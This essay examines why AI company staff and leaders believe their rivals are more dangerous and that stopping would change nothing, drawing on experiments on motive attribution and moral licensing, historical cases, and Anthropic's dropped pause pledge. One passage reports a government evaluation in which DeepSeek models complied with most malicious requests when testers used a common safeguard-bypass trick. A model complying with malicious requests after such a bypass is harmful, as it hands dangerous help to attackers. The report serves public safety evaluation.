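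The open letter's wording also made it easy to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the drafters for asking only for the means to slow down later, and not for any company to slow down now, so that people could support it whatever they thought of the present pace. The signers also accept a central premise of the lesser-evil claim when they write that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An employee could therefore sign without hesitation whether she thought her employer was the safest in the world or the most dangerous.

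The signers also don't speak for all their colleagues. They came from nearly a dozen companies, and even if all 1,171 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than a quarter of its staff by November. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or never seen the document.

An earlier letter in 2026 went further against employers' interests. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on the military use of AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating for an arrangement that Anthropic had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers argued that government pressure to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

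John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, saying that it helps to create common knowledge. This could matter because, in Bénabou's model, a worried employee who thinks her colleagues are ignoring the danger may do better to ignore it too, but if she learns that they are facing it, she does better to face it as well. She could learn from the July signatures that colleagues were facing the danger of AI in general, but not how many of them doubt that their own company is safer than the one that would replace it.

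## How people come to believe that rivals are worse and that stopping would change nothing

An employee who trusts her own company will think it right to stay in the race only if she also believes that whoever would otherwise lead is more dangerous (rival risk) and that this competitor would take her company's place (replacement probability). She can't check either belief from inside the company. Experiments show that people readily attribute bad motives to opponents and find it easier to do harm when they think it would happen anyway. But in some of these experiments the suspicious people were the accurate ones, and in some the harm would in fact have happened anyway.

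### Suspicion that pays

In *Conveniently upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) tested whether people think worse of someone when they have more to gain by treating him badly. An "allocator" and a partner each started with ten tokens, and the allocator decided how to divide the 20 between them. Meanwhile, the partner chose the price at which the experimenter would buy all the tokens, and could accept a side payment for choosing a low one. An allocator who believed that her partner had accepted this bribe could take his tokens without feeling guilty.

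Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two. Partners didn't know which limit applied, so allocators had no reason to expect partners to behave differently because of it. Yet allocators who could take more thought more partners were corrupt, even with a prize for guessing correctly.

In *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020) complicated the apparent explanation that people think badly of others to excuse their own greed. They compared the guesses with what the partners had actually done. They also repeated the game in Zurich with 212 people and asked 55 outsiders, who had nothing to gain from thinking badly of anyone, to guess too.

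| Experiment | Guess of those who could take 2 | Guess of those who could take 8 | Outsiders' guess | Partners who were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues, first version | 49% | 69% | | 75% |
| Di Tella and colleagues, second version | 48% | 64% | | 66% |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 33% | 47% | 46% | 42% |

In all three, people with little to gain thought too well of their partners. Having more to gain made people more cynical, but no more than the facts warranted, so they came closer to the truth.

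Ging-Jehli and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Leaving out the prize for accuracy, an allocator's satisfaction is roughly:

value of own share + (how deserving the partner seems × value of the partner's share) − cost of fooling oneself

The partner nearly always keeps something, and the more he keeps, the more pleasant it is for the allocator to think he deserves it. An allocator who can't take much therefore has the most reason to think well of him. The model assumes that she already wishes him well. That assumption doesn't hold for the head of an AI company who would be delighted to see a competitor fail, so we can't count on him to judge that competitor too generously.

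The original result also reversed when Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar game with a larger sample and more neutral wording. Of the allocators who could take only two tokens, 86% thought their partner had made the unfair choice, compared with 57% of those who could take eight. In fact, 80% of partners had made it. So there is only weak evidence that a chance of gain, by itself, makes people think worse of strangers.

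Ging-Jehli and colleagues also designed a game that is more like an arms race. Two players start with ten chips each. The first can take as many of the second player's chips as she likes. The second can then take chips from her, but he must give up half a chip for each one he takes, so he can't take any if she has left him with none. A first player who fears her opponent can protect herself completely by taking all ten of his chips.

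Of 80 first players, 50 did that. On average, first players expected an opponent they left alone to take 6.7 chips, while neutral observers expected 6.3 and the true average was 5.6. These differences were small enough to be chance, so the first players as a group were not unusually cynical.

Players who struck first by taking everything expected to lose 8.2 chips if they held back, while the others expected to lose 4.2. The attackers overestimated the threat by about 2.5 chips, and the rest underestimated it by 1.4. Some attackers may have talked themselves into their fears after choosing, since the researchers asked about beliefs only then. But the result could arise without any distortion, because opinions about the opponent varied and the people with the worst opinions acted on them.

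I think this matters more for AI than the corruption game does, because people choose whether to enter the race. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI distrusted the leading developer enough to start another one. Plenty of equally qualified people trusted Google enough and didn't start a company. So we should expect founders to overestimate rival risk on average, even if each weighed the evidence honestly.

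### Better motives for oneself than for others

The volunteers in Dunning's studies expected other people to be a little more generous than they turned out to be, so people aren't always cynical about how others will behave, but they are more cynical about others' motives. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, cites a survey of 486 people preparing to apply to law school. In it, 64% said they wanted to be lawyers because the law interested them, but only 12% thought this was true of their peers. Most thought their peers were motivated by money.

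Heath tested such guesses by asking 74 business students to rank eight motives for working, such as pay, job security and learning new things, and then to predict how managers and customer service staff at Citibank had ranked them. The students predicted that both groups would put pay first, but both had put it seventh. Their predictions for the service staff correlated negatively with the real rankings, at −0.30 on average.

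Heath offered $10 for predictions above a modest level of accuracy. About half the students expected to win it, but 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else wanted what they wanted, 62% would have won.

Bank staff may have claimed nobler motives than they had, in which case the students were less wrong than they seem. The students also didn't clearly misjudge their own classmates in this way, so familiarity may help. Still, an Anthropic researcher who assumes that people join OpenAI or Meta for the money would probably be closer to the truth if she assumed that they join for much the same reasons she joined Anthropic.

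A rival's motives are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A company that only wants profits may be careful because an accident would be expensive, while an idealistic one may take risks the first would avoid because it thinks so much depends on winning.

In open conflict, people suspect their rivals of worse motives than greed. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans how much each party was motivated by love of its own side and by hatred of the other. People rated their own party higher on love (4.47) than on hate (3.63), and the other party higher on hate (4.56) than on love (3.53). Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern in large representative samples, though Palestinians rated their own side almost as high on hate as on love.

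The two sides contradict each other on this, so they can't both be right. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean only the difference in how people answer, but they also cite earlier research suggesting that love of one's own side drives aggression between groups at least as much as hatred does. If so, people are mistaken mainly about the other side's motives.

In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed more of Palestinian violence to hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). These relationships are weak and may run in both directions, but they suggest how suspicion could affect both estimates. A developer who thinks a competitor's leaders are malicious will expect them to build something dangerous and to refuse any agreement to slow down, which makes stopping look pointless.

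One suspicion could then lead a developer to overestimate both the rival's risk and the chance of being replaced. In the invented example from earlier, staying carried a risk of 16% and leaving a risk of 17%. Suppose the rival's true risk is 19%, not the estimated 20%, and the true chance of replacement is 75%, not 80%. If the developer corrects only one estimate, staying still comes out slightly better. Correcting both lowers the risk of leaving to 15.5%, so the developer should stop.

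Paying people to be accurate can reduce their suspicion that rivals act out of hatred. In the final experiment by Waytz and colleagues, with 331 Democrats and Republicans, half could earn money for describing the other party's motives accurately. They rated its hatred at 4.35 on average and its love at 4.70, while those offered no reward rated its hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who could earn money were also somewhat more optimistic about resolving the conflict. They may just have been guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear. Waytz and colleagues also tried an appeal to empathy, asking Israelis to imagine a typical Palestinian caring for his family and grieving for the dead, but these Israelis were as suspicious as those who had simply thought about a typical Palestinian's life.

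The auditing advisers described earlier stayed biased even though they were paid for accuracy, so bonuses don't always remove bias. But an AI company could, at very little cost, have its staff bet on what competitors will do and then check how often they were too pessimistic.

### Harm that would happen anyway

The second belief, that stopping would change nothing, leads to the replacement excuse. In the best-known experiment relevant to this excuse, Falk and Szech (*Morals and Markets*, 2013) offered people money to let a healthy laboratory mouse die. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less. Other participants traded as buyers or as sellers, who each had charge of a mouse. When one seller bargained with one buyer, about 72% of sellers let the mouse die for €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, about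 76% did.

In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk explains the effect partly by saying that traders in a large market can tell themselves that someone else will buy or sell if they don't. Szech added that markets made little difference for goods with no moral significance, where nobody needs an excuse.

I don't think the figures strongly support the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. A seller with only one buyer could save his mouse by refusing, because no competitor could step in. Yet most of the increase appeared in this situation, from 46% among people deciding alone to 72%. Competition added only four points, which could easily be chance with so few sellers. Bargaining with someone who wants the deal, or seeing others make deals, may have mattered more. The traders also had several rounds in which to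 give in, while people deciding alone chose once. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, went further and argued that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way.

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) much better isolates the effect of believing that someone else will cause the harm anyway. In its experiment, each group of eight people was assigned eight mice, and each member could take money or refuse it. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died, so refusing saved them only if the other seven also refused. Significantly more people took the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. Their beliefs about how much their own choice affected the outcome were a main reason.

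Those who thought they had little influence were right. If each of the other seven is as likely to accept as people deciding alone, 46% of whom accepted, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3%. Someone who refuses therefore gives up €10 and almost certainly saves nothing.

That calculation is correct for each member but leads to a terrible result for the group. Even if all eight would rather have saved the mice than taken the money, each could conclude that refusing was futile because the other seven would not refuse. The excuse is true because each member expects the others to use it, and it would be false if all eight made a binding promise to refuse.

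In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir found that people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else would do so if they didn't. There was no such effect when a social norm condemned the act, meaning that people broadly agreed it was immoral.

A biologist who made a pandemic virus for sale would get little sympathy for arguing that a colleague would have made it anyway. AI researchers have not similarly agreed that it is wrong to build a system with a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, so the same excuse is still acceptable among them. Repeating the excuse may also help keep it acceptable, because each time a prominent developer says the technology is coming regardless, a norm against building it becomes a bit harder to establish.

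### When replacement is real

The claim "if I don't do it, someone else will" may be both an excuse and true. We can judge whether it is true by looking at what happened when a developer held back.

In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on restricting the US Defense Department's use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government broke with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement. For that contract, the probability that a rival would replace Anthropic turned out to be close to 1, though the companies disagreed about whether OpenAI had secured the same limits.

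Rivals can take months or longer to replace a product that a developer withholds. Anthropic had trained the first Claude by the spring of 2022 but kept it for research, and Google had built capable chatbots even earlier without opening them to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so holding back delayed the arrival of such products by months, perhaps by more than a year in Google's case, but did not prevent it. People who say that stopping changes nothing usually give this delay no value, though it is worth something if safety research makes progress in the meantime.

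A leading developer that stopped altogether would be harder to replace than one that gave up a contract or a product, as in these cases. Competitors would gain some of its researchers and computing capacity, but they would also have one less company to catch up with. Nobody has seen this happen at the frontier. Several companies are now close to one another, so I would guess that the chance of replacement is high if only one stops. It would be much lower if they all stopped together. Leaders who confidently say that stopping is futile rarely specify whether they mean one company or all of them.

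### The German bomb and the missile gap

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he explained that he had disliked the idea from the start and accepted it only because he thought German scientists might build a bomb for Hitler, and that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. He was making the lesser-evil claim about an exceptionally bad rival.

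Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, before most of the American project existed, but the Allies couldn't know this. By late 1944 they had captured documents showing how little the Germans had achieved, and when Rotblat heard that Germany had given up, he asked to leave the project. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit it on grounds of conscience. The work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan that August.

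Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others said the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some thought the work should stop but worried about their careers. The physicist Robert Wilson, who also stayed, said decades later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany was beaten, and that leaving wasn't something people were considering at the time.

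The scientists who stayed could honestly have concluded that the war with Japan, which was still killing enormous numbers of people, was as good a reason to continue as fear of Germany had been. But if that fear had been what kept most of them there, its disappearance should have led to more than one resignation, or at least a serious debate about resigning. For many, it had probably become one of several justifications for work they already wanted to finish.

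The Soviet Union did build its own atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped its scientists by passing them the American design. The American project, begun to stay ahead of Nazi Germany, therefore helped another rival get the bomb sooner.

In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was well ahead, and the Soviet Union seems to have had about four launchers.

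Much of the error came from honest uncertainty about a closed country whose leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was turning out missiles like sausages. But the Air Force, which stood to get more missiles and bombers, gave the highest forecasts of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The services had access to much the same evidence, so at least some of the difference probably came from what each one wanted. The Army and Navy happened to be closer to the truth, but their interests would have led them to a low estimate anyway.

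Even after the correction, the United States built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In both cases a mistaken fear helped to start a program that continued after the fear had gone. AI developers could guard against this by writing down now what evidence about their rivals would persuade them to slow down. If a developer can't think of any, its decision to keep going doesn't depend on its estimate of its rivals.

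### What AI leaders say about one another

In March 2026, days after OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, *The Information* published a memo that Dario Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff. In it, he dismissed much of OpenAI's approach as "safety theater" and said OpenAI had accepted the deal mainly to placate its employees, whereas Anthropic had actually cared about preventing abuses. He then apologized for the tone, saying he had written the memo on a difficult day and that it did not reflect his considered views.

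The memo was private, but it went to staff whose loyalty Amodei needed in a crisis. In it, he attributes his own side's conduct to principle and the other side's to expediency, a pattern that Waytz and colleagues found in political parties. He may still have been right. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance. His concession is better evidence of how OpenAI behaved than anything in the memo, but it is weak evidence of why OpenAI signed.

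Altman had been just as harsh a month earlier, when Anthropic ran television commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots. He called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and Anthropic "authoritarian", and said the company wanted to control what people do with AI.

Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed at the same time as his business interests. In February 2026 he accused Claude of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil". By July, when Anthropic was buying computing capacity from his company, he was praising Amodei's principles. He may have learned something in between, but the most visible change was the contract. An outsider who relied on his statements to judge how dangerous Anthropic is would have had to change that judgment drastically within five months.

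A 2017 email that later emerged in Musk's lawsuit shows how easily a fear about a rival can apply to the person who holds it. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and his fellow OpenAI founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, and that it was therefore a bad idea to set up OpenAI in a way that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Each man thought power would be safer with him than with the man he feared. Sutskever and Brockman at least proposed a structure that nobody could dominate, so that safety wouldn't depend on anyone's character.

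A developer's remarks that its rivals are more dangerous should hardly change an outsider's estimate of the risk those rivals pose, just as a company's praise of itself should carry little weight. Specific claims about conduct, such as the terms of a contract or the date of a safety report, are more useful.

### Where the suspicion is justified

Some developers have been less careful than others. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the same week without the kind of safety report that its main competitors usually publish. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request, which led to investigations in several countries. Other companies' models have also failed badly, but it was easy to foresee that people would use a public image generator to undress strangers in photos.

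Tests also provide evidence about Chinese developers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The center has an obvious interest in American companies looking better, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the test. The safety grades that outside groups publish also differ considerably between companies.

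So not all talk of worse rivals is self-flattery. But resisting malicious requests is only one part of avoiding a catastrophe, and a company with poor safeguards today may not be capable enough to lead. The comparison also depends on which rival would step in. Suppose the developer in the invented example has two competitors, a fairly careful one with a risk of 16% and a reckless one with a risk of 30%. If the careful one has a 70% chance of taking its place and the reckless one 10%, leaving carries a risk of 0.7 × 16 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 15.2%, and the developer should leave. If the chances are 50% and 30%, leaving carries a risk of 18%, and it should stay. The reckless company's own risk is the same in both cases, so its record can't settle whether the developer should stay without some evidence of how likely that company is to take the developer's place.

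## How good intentions and past good deeds excuse later choices

A developer that joins the race as the lesser evil usually promises to behave better than its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both published rules for handling dangerous models, and both later revised them to allow themselves more leeway if a competitor is less careful. They may have had good reasons, but people who loosen a promise rarely feel they are doing anything wrong. Psychologists have several explanations. One of the best known is moral licensing, the idea that people feel freer to act badly after acting well, but the evidence for it has become much weaker.

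### Acting against one's own standards

In *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest*, Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji (2005) described systematic limits that lead people to act against their own ethical standards without noticing. They called this bounded ethicality, after "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for the limits on how well people can reason. They argued that people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, and that this self-image keeps them from seeing their conflicts of interest. When a safety test threatens a launch date, an executive who would refuse a bribe may notice no temptation and see only a disagreement about the schedule.

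The valuation experiments with advisers fit this account well, since the advisers greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. Bounded ethicality doesn't depend on the famous research on everyday dishonesty that journals have since retracted. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment. Journals retracted three more of Francesca Gino's papers in 2023.

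*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) described how people can come to see a moral decision as a business or technical one. Euphemisms make this easier, and so do small steps, because each looks much like the one before. In a 1999 experiment, the same researchers asked people to play managers in an industry that had agreed to cut its pollution. People broke the agreement more often when doing so carried a small fine than when it carried none, and they were more likely to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

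A safety policy could have the same side effect inside an AI company by letting staff ask whether a model passed the policy's tests instead of whether releasing it is right. The question about tests is easier to answer, but it may be the wrong one if the tests are poor. Written rules are still better than none, because outsiders can see when a company changes them.

Another weakness of promises is that people make them in advance. In *The Ethical Mirage*, Tenbrunsel, Diekmann and colleagues (2010) argued that people expect to behave ethically, then do what they want when the time comes, and afterwards remember having behaved better than they did. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) give an example of the gap between expectation and behavior. They asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one.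 When the researchers put other women through such an interview, all of them answered every question.

The women who predicted they would refuse were sincere, but they were thinking about their principles and not about how much they would want the job or how awkward refusing would feel. A company that promises to pause if its models become too dangerous is making a similar prediction, years ahead and before it knows what it would lose by pausing. People who misremember having kept their standards last time see no reason to expect trouble next time, which makes the error hard to correct. The evidence for this memory error is weaker than the evidence for the prediction error, and a company with a published policy can less easily misremember what it promised.

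### Looking mild beside something worse

The psychologist Albert Bandura listed eight ways people avoid condemning themselves for harmful acts. One is advantageous comparison, which makes an act look mild by comparing it with a worse one. Bandura's examples include Americans who played down the destruction of the Vietnam War by saying it saved the Vietnamese from enslavement by communists.

The lesser-evil claim is a comparison of this kind, but it can still be correct. Bandura explained why such comparisons relieve guilt, and correct ones relieve it too. For example, a firefighter who burns a strip of forest to stop a larger fire is right to compare the two.

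The comparison can mislead even when every fact in it is true. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 1% if all five protect their models well and 5% if terrorists can use even one of them. If none of the five protects its model, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the chance of an attack, because the terrorists could use one of the other four, yet together the five models add four percentage points. AI developers call the added danger from one company's model its marginal risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI allow for arguments about it in their safety policies.

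### Whether good deeds license bad ones

Moral licensing would be an easy explanation for a reckless decision by a safety-minded company. Staff who had spent years on safety research would feel they had earned some slack. Monin and Miller (2001) made the idea popular. In one of their experiments, participants who were given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements were afterwards more willing to say that a stereotypically male job suited men better. In another, people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to prefer a white applicant for the next.

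Researchers usually explain licensing in one of two ways. People may treat good deeds as credit that offsets a later act they know is bad. Or a good deed may serve as a credential that changes how they interpret the later act, so that someone who has just rejected sexism doesn't see her next choice as sexist. The second would be more worrying in an AI company, because staff who think "we are the safety company" might not recognize a careless decision as careless.

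Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* that the original effect was very large, at 0.87 standard deviations. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 studies in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* and found an average effect of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that weaker results often went unpublished.

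Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to correct for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*. They first cleaned the data of a later, larger meta-analysis. It had recorded one effect of about 0.5 as more than 3 because the original paper had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations. The cleaning left 76 effects with an average of 0.27.

Kuper and Bott's first correction relies on the fact that small studies are imprecise and reach statistical significance only if they find a large effect. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Kuper and Bott fitted a line to this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and got −0.05, or no licensing. Their second correction, which estimates how likely nonsignificant results are to go unpublished and adjusts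 for the missing ones, gave 0.18. They thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

New experiments have mostly supported the lower figures. Many Labs 3 repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 people and found an effect of 0.15. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated another with 932 people. The effect was close to zero when participants chose between ethnic groups. It was reversed when they chose between men and women, so people who had first hired someone from a disadvantaged group showed less apparent prejudice afterwards.

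Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature to address the possible objection that these teams had happened to pick experiments unusually unlikely to replicate. They repeated the studies online with two and a half times as many people. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in 2 of 25 in the repeats, and one of those 2 was only marginally significant. Five showed the opposite, with people who had done good going on to do more good, and the other 18 showed no clear effect.

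The original studies were also much too small. If the true effects are as small as those in the repeats, the typical original study had an 11% chance of detecting its effect. So many successes from such weak tests would be very surprising unless researchers had chosen which results to report.

Licensing may still occur when the second act is harmful. Ferguson and colleagues point out that earlier meta-analyses included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing. When they added the remaining studies, for a total of 217 effects from 31,242 people, they found reliable licensing only for harmful second acts, such as cheating (0.25). People who had done one good deed did not reliably do fewer good deeds afterwards. People who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to help again when they then received a larger one.

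*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. Licensing was moderate when other people could observe the participants (an effect size of 0.51) and absent when nobody could (−0.01). The data from observed participants were about nine times more likely if licensing exists than if it doesn't, while the data from unobserved participants were about nine times less likely. This would explain why online replications fail, since people at home on their computers feel unobserved. It also suggests that a good deed licenses later behaviour by improving a person's reputation, and much less by satisfying their conscience.

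In the table, the last column translates each effect into the chance that a random person who has done something good then behaves worse than a random person who hasn't. If there is no licensing, that chance is 50%. (The conversion assumes that behavior follows a bell curve.)

| Estimate | Effect size | Chance of behaving worse |
|---|---|---|
| Monin and Miller's original | 0.87 | 73% |
| Blanken and colleagues | 0.31 | 59% |
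| Kuper and Bott, after correction | −0.05 to 0.18 | 49–55% |
| Many Labs 3 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Xiao and colleagues, choices about ethnicity | 0.02 to 0.08 | 51–52% |
| Xiao and colleagues, choices about gender | −0.50 to −0.38 | 36–39% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, harmful acts only | 0.25 | 57% |
| Rotella and colleagues, observed | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues, unobserved | −0.01 | 50% |

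So licensing is probably tiny or absent in private. It could be moderate in public, but that needs to be tested in a large new experiment designed for the purpose. Critics of AI companies therefore shouldn't argue that a good safety record makes a company more likely to misbehave. A record of caution could just as well predict more caution, particularly if being cautious required a large sacrifice. Donnelly and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that good deeds requiring sacrifice lead to consistency and easy ones lead to licensing, though they stress that nobody understands the conditions well. If that work is right, Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is a better sign of future caution than any pledge, because a company gives up nothing on the day it makes a pledge.

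An employer's good works might also make its workers feel entitled to behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people for real paid work and introduced a program of corporate social responsibility, meaning good works by the firm outside its ordinary business. The program led 24% more workers to shirk their main duties. If 10% would have shirked without the program, about 12% would shirk with it. Their earlier working paper gave a figure of 20%, from more than 3,000 workers.

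List and Momeni think licensing explains the pattern, but the workers may also have assumed that a generous firm would be lenient. Chicago Booth notes that they were gig workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they had no attachment to the firm they cheated. An AI researcher who is proud of her employer's charity might skip a tedious safety check for similar reasons. But she is far more attached to her company than the gig workers were to the firm, and loyal employees are more likely to misbehave to help their employer than to harm it.

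### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched each level of dangerous capability with the safeguards it would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

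Anthropic's stated reason, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a version of the lesser-evil claim: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

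Anthropic (2026) described three other problems in a post on the same day. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove that they were dangerous but ruled out a confident claim that they were safe, and slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had come out. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

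The third problem can't by itself justify dropping the pledge, because Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly this situation, when it couldn't build a safeguard in time. Anthropic now judged that pausing while its rivals continued would do more harm than good. That judgment depends on how dangerous its rivals are and how likely they are to take its place, and Anthropic gave no estimate of either. It also already had well-funded rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The slow response of governments was the more important new development, since Anthropic had expected them to help coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable.

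On a less flattering reading, Anthropic loosened its promise as it became harder to keep. Its 2023 policy allowed it to relax the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In 2026 it gave up the pledge before anything like this had happened, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

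Anthropic made smaller changes in between. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to up to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Each change had a technical explanation, and a company can learn that some of its early rules were bad. Anthropic also added requirements over the same period, including a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself and regular public reports on risk. Ethical fading and honest learning would both produce a series of small, well-explained changes.

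Two facts count against the drift reading. GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in force. Anthropic also considered keeping the pledge on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy. It changed the rules openly instead and accepted public criticism for doing so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some no longer trust safety commitments from any AI company.

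Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. A firm promise to pause similarly protects a company against what it will want later, when a pause would cost it billions. Anthropic may be right that its promise had become unwise, but it decided this when it already had a great deal to lose by keeping the promise.

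Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to show that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, it will match them. In both cases, Anthropic has to hold back only if it has good evidence, so uncertainty leaves it free to continue. The students who retested their strips of paper only when the result was unwelcome also set a higher standard for one conclusion than for the other. A developer that wants to keep going could easily decide that the evidence of its lead is never clear enough.

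The change could also weaken Anthropic's case for taking part in the race. In the invented example from earlier, the developer's own risk was 14%, and staying in the race was no longer the lesser evil if that risk exceeded 15%. If the promise to pause had been lowering the risk by just two percentage points, dropping the promise to stay competitive would raise the risk to 16%, and competing would no longer be justified.

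Outsiders can't tell from the policy itself which reading is correct, but other evidence could help.

| Evidence | If competition is the real reason | If the promise drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Internal papers from before the change | Estimates of how long a pause would last and who would take over | Discussion of launches and revenue, with the argument about rivals added late |
| Anthropic gains a clear lead | It delays a model until it can show that the risk is contained | It decides that rivals are closer than they seemed |
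| Rivals adopt strong safeguards | It restores a binding promise | It finds a new reason not to |
| Staff judge the same change under a rival's name | They approve of it equally | They call it a broken promise |

The last test would be cheap. An outside researcher could describe the change to employees of several developers, tell a random half that Anthropic had made it and the rest that OpenAI had, and compare their opinions. The other tests will take longer, but Anthropic could make the first one possible now by showing its internal papers to someone independent.

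### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

About two weeks before the new policy, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which works on model safety. He wrote in a public statement that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society at large, and at Anthropic, where people constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* takes this to suggest that the company has moved away from its founding principles.

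That goes a little further than Sharma's words. He described a pressure and a difficulty, but he didn't name a decision that Anthropic got wrong or claim that it had become worse than its rivals. He also included himself, which people with a grudge rarely do. His statement is good evidence that a senior safety researcher noticed the kind of gap between values and conduct that Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe. He didn't mention the pause pledge in that passage, so his statement is weak evidence about it. Staff at other developers may also feel the same pressure without saying so.

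Anthropic described the danger more mildly to investors in its prospectus. thezvi notes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The wording could be a sign of ethical fading, but it could also be tact toward investors, in which case Anthropic would do more for safety than it told them. Anthropic's private discussions of risk would be better evidence of which explanation is right than a document written by lawyers.

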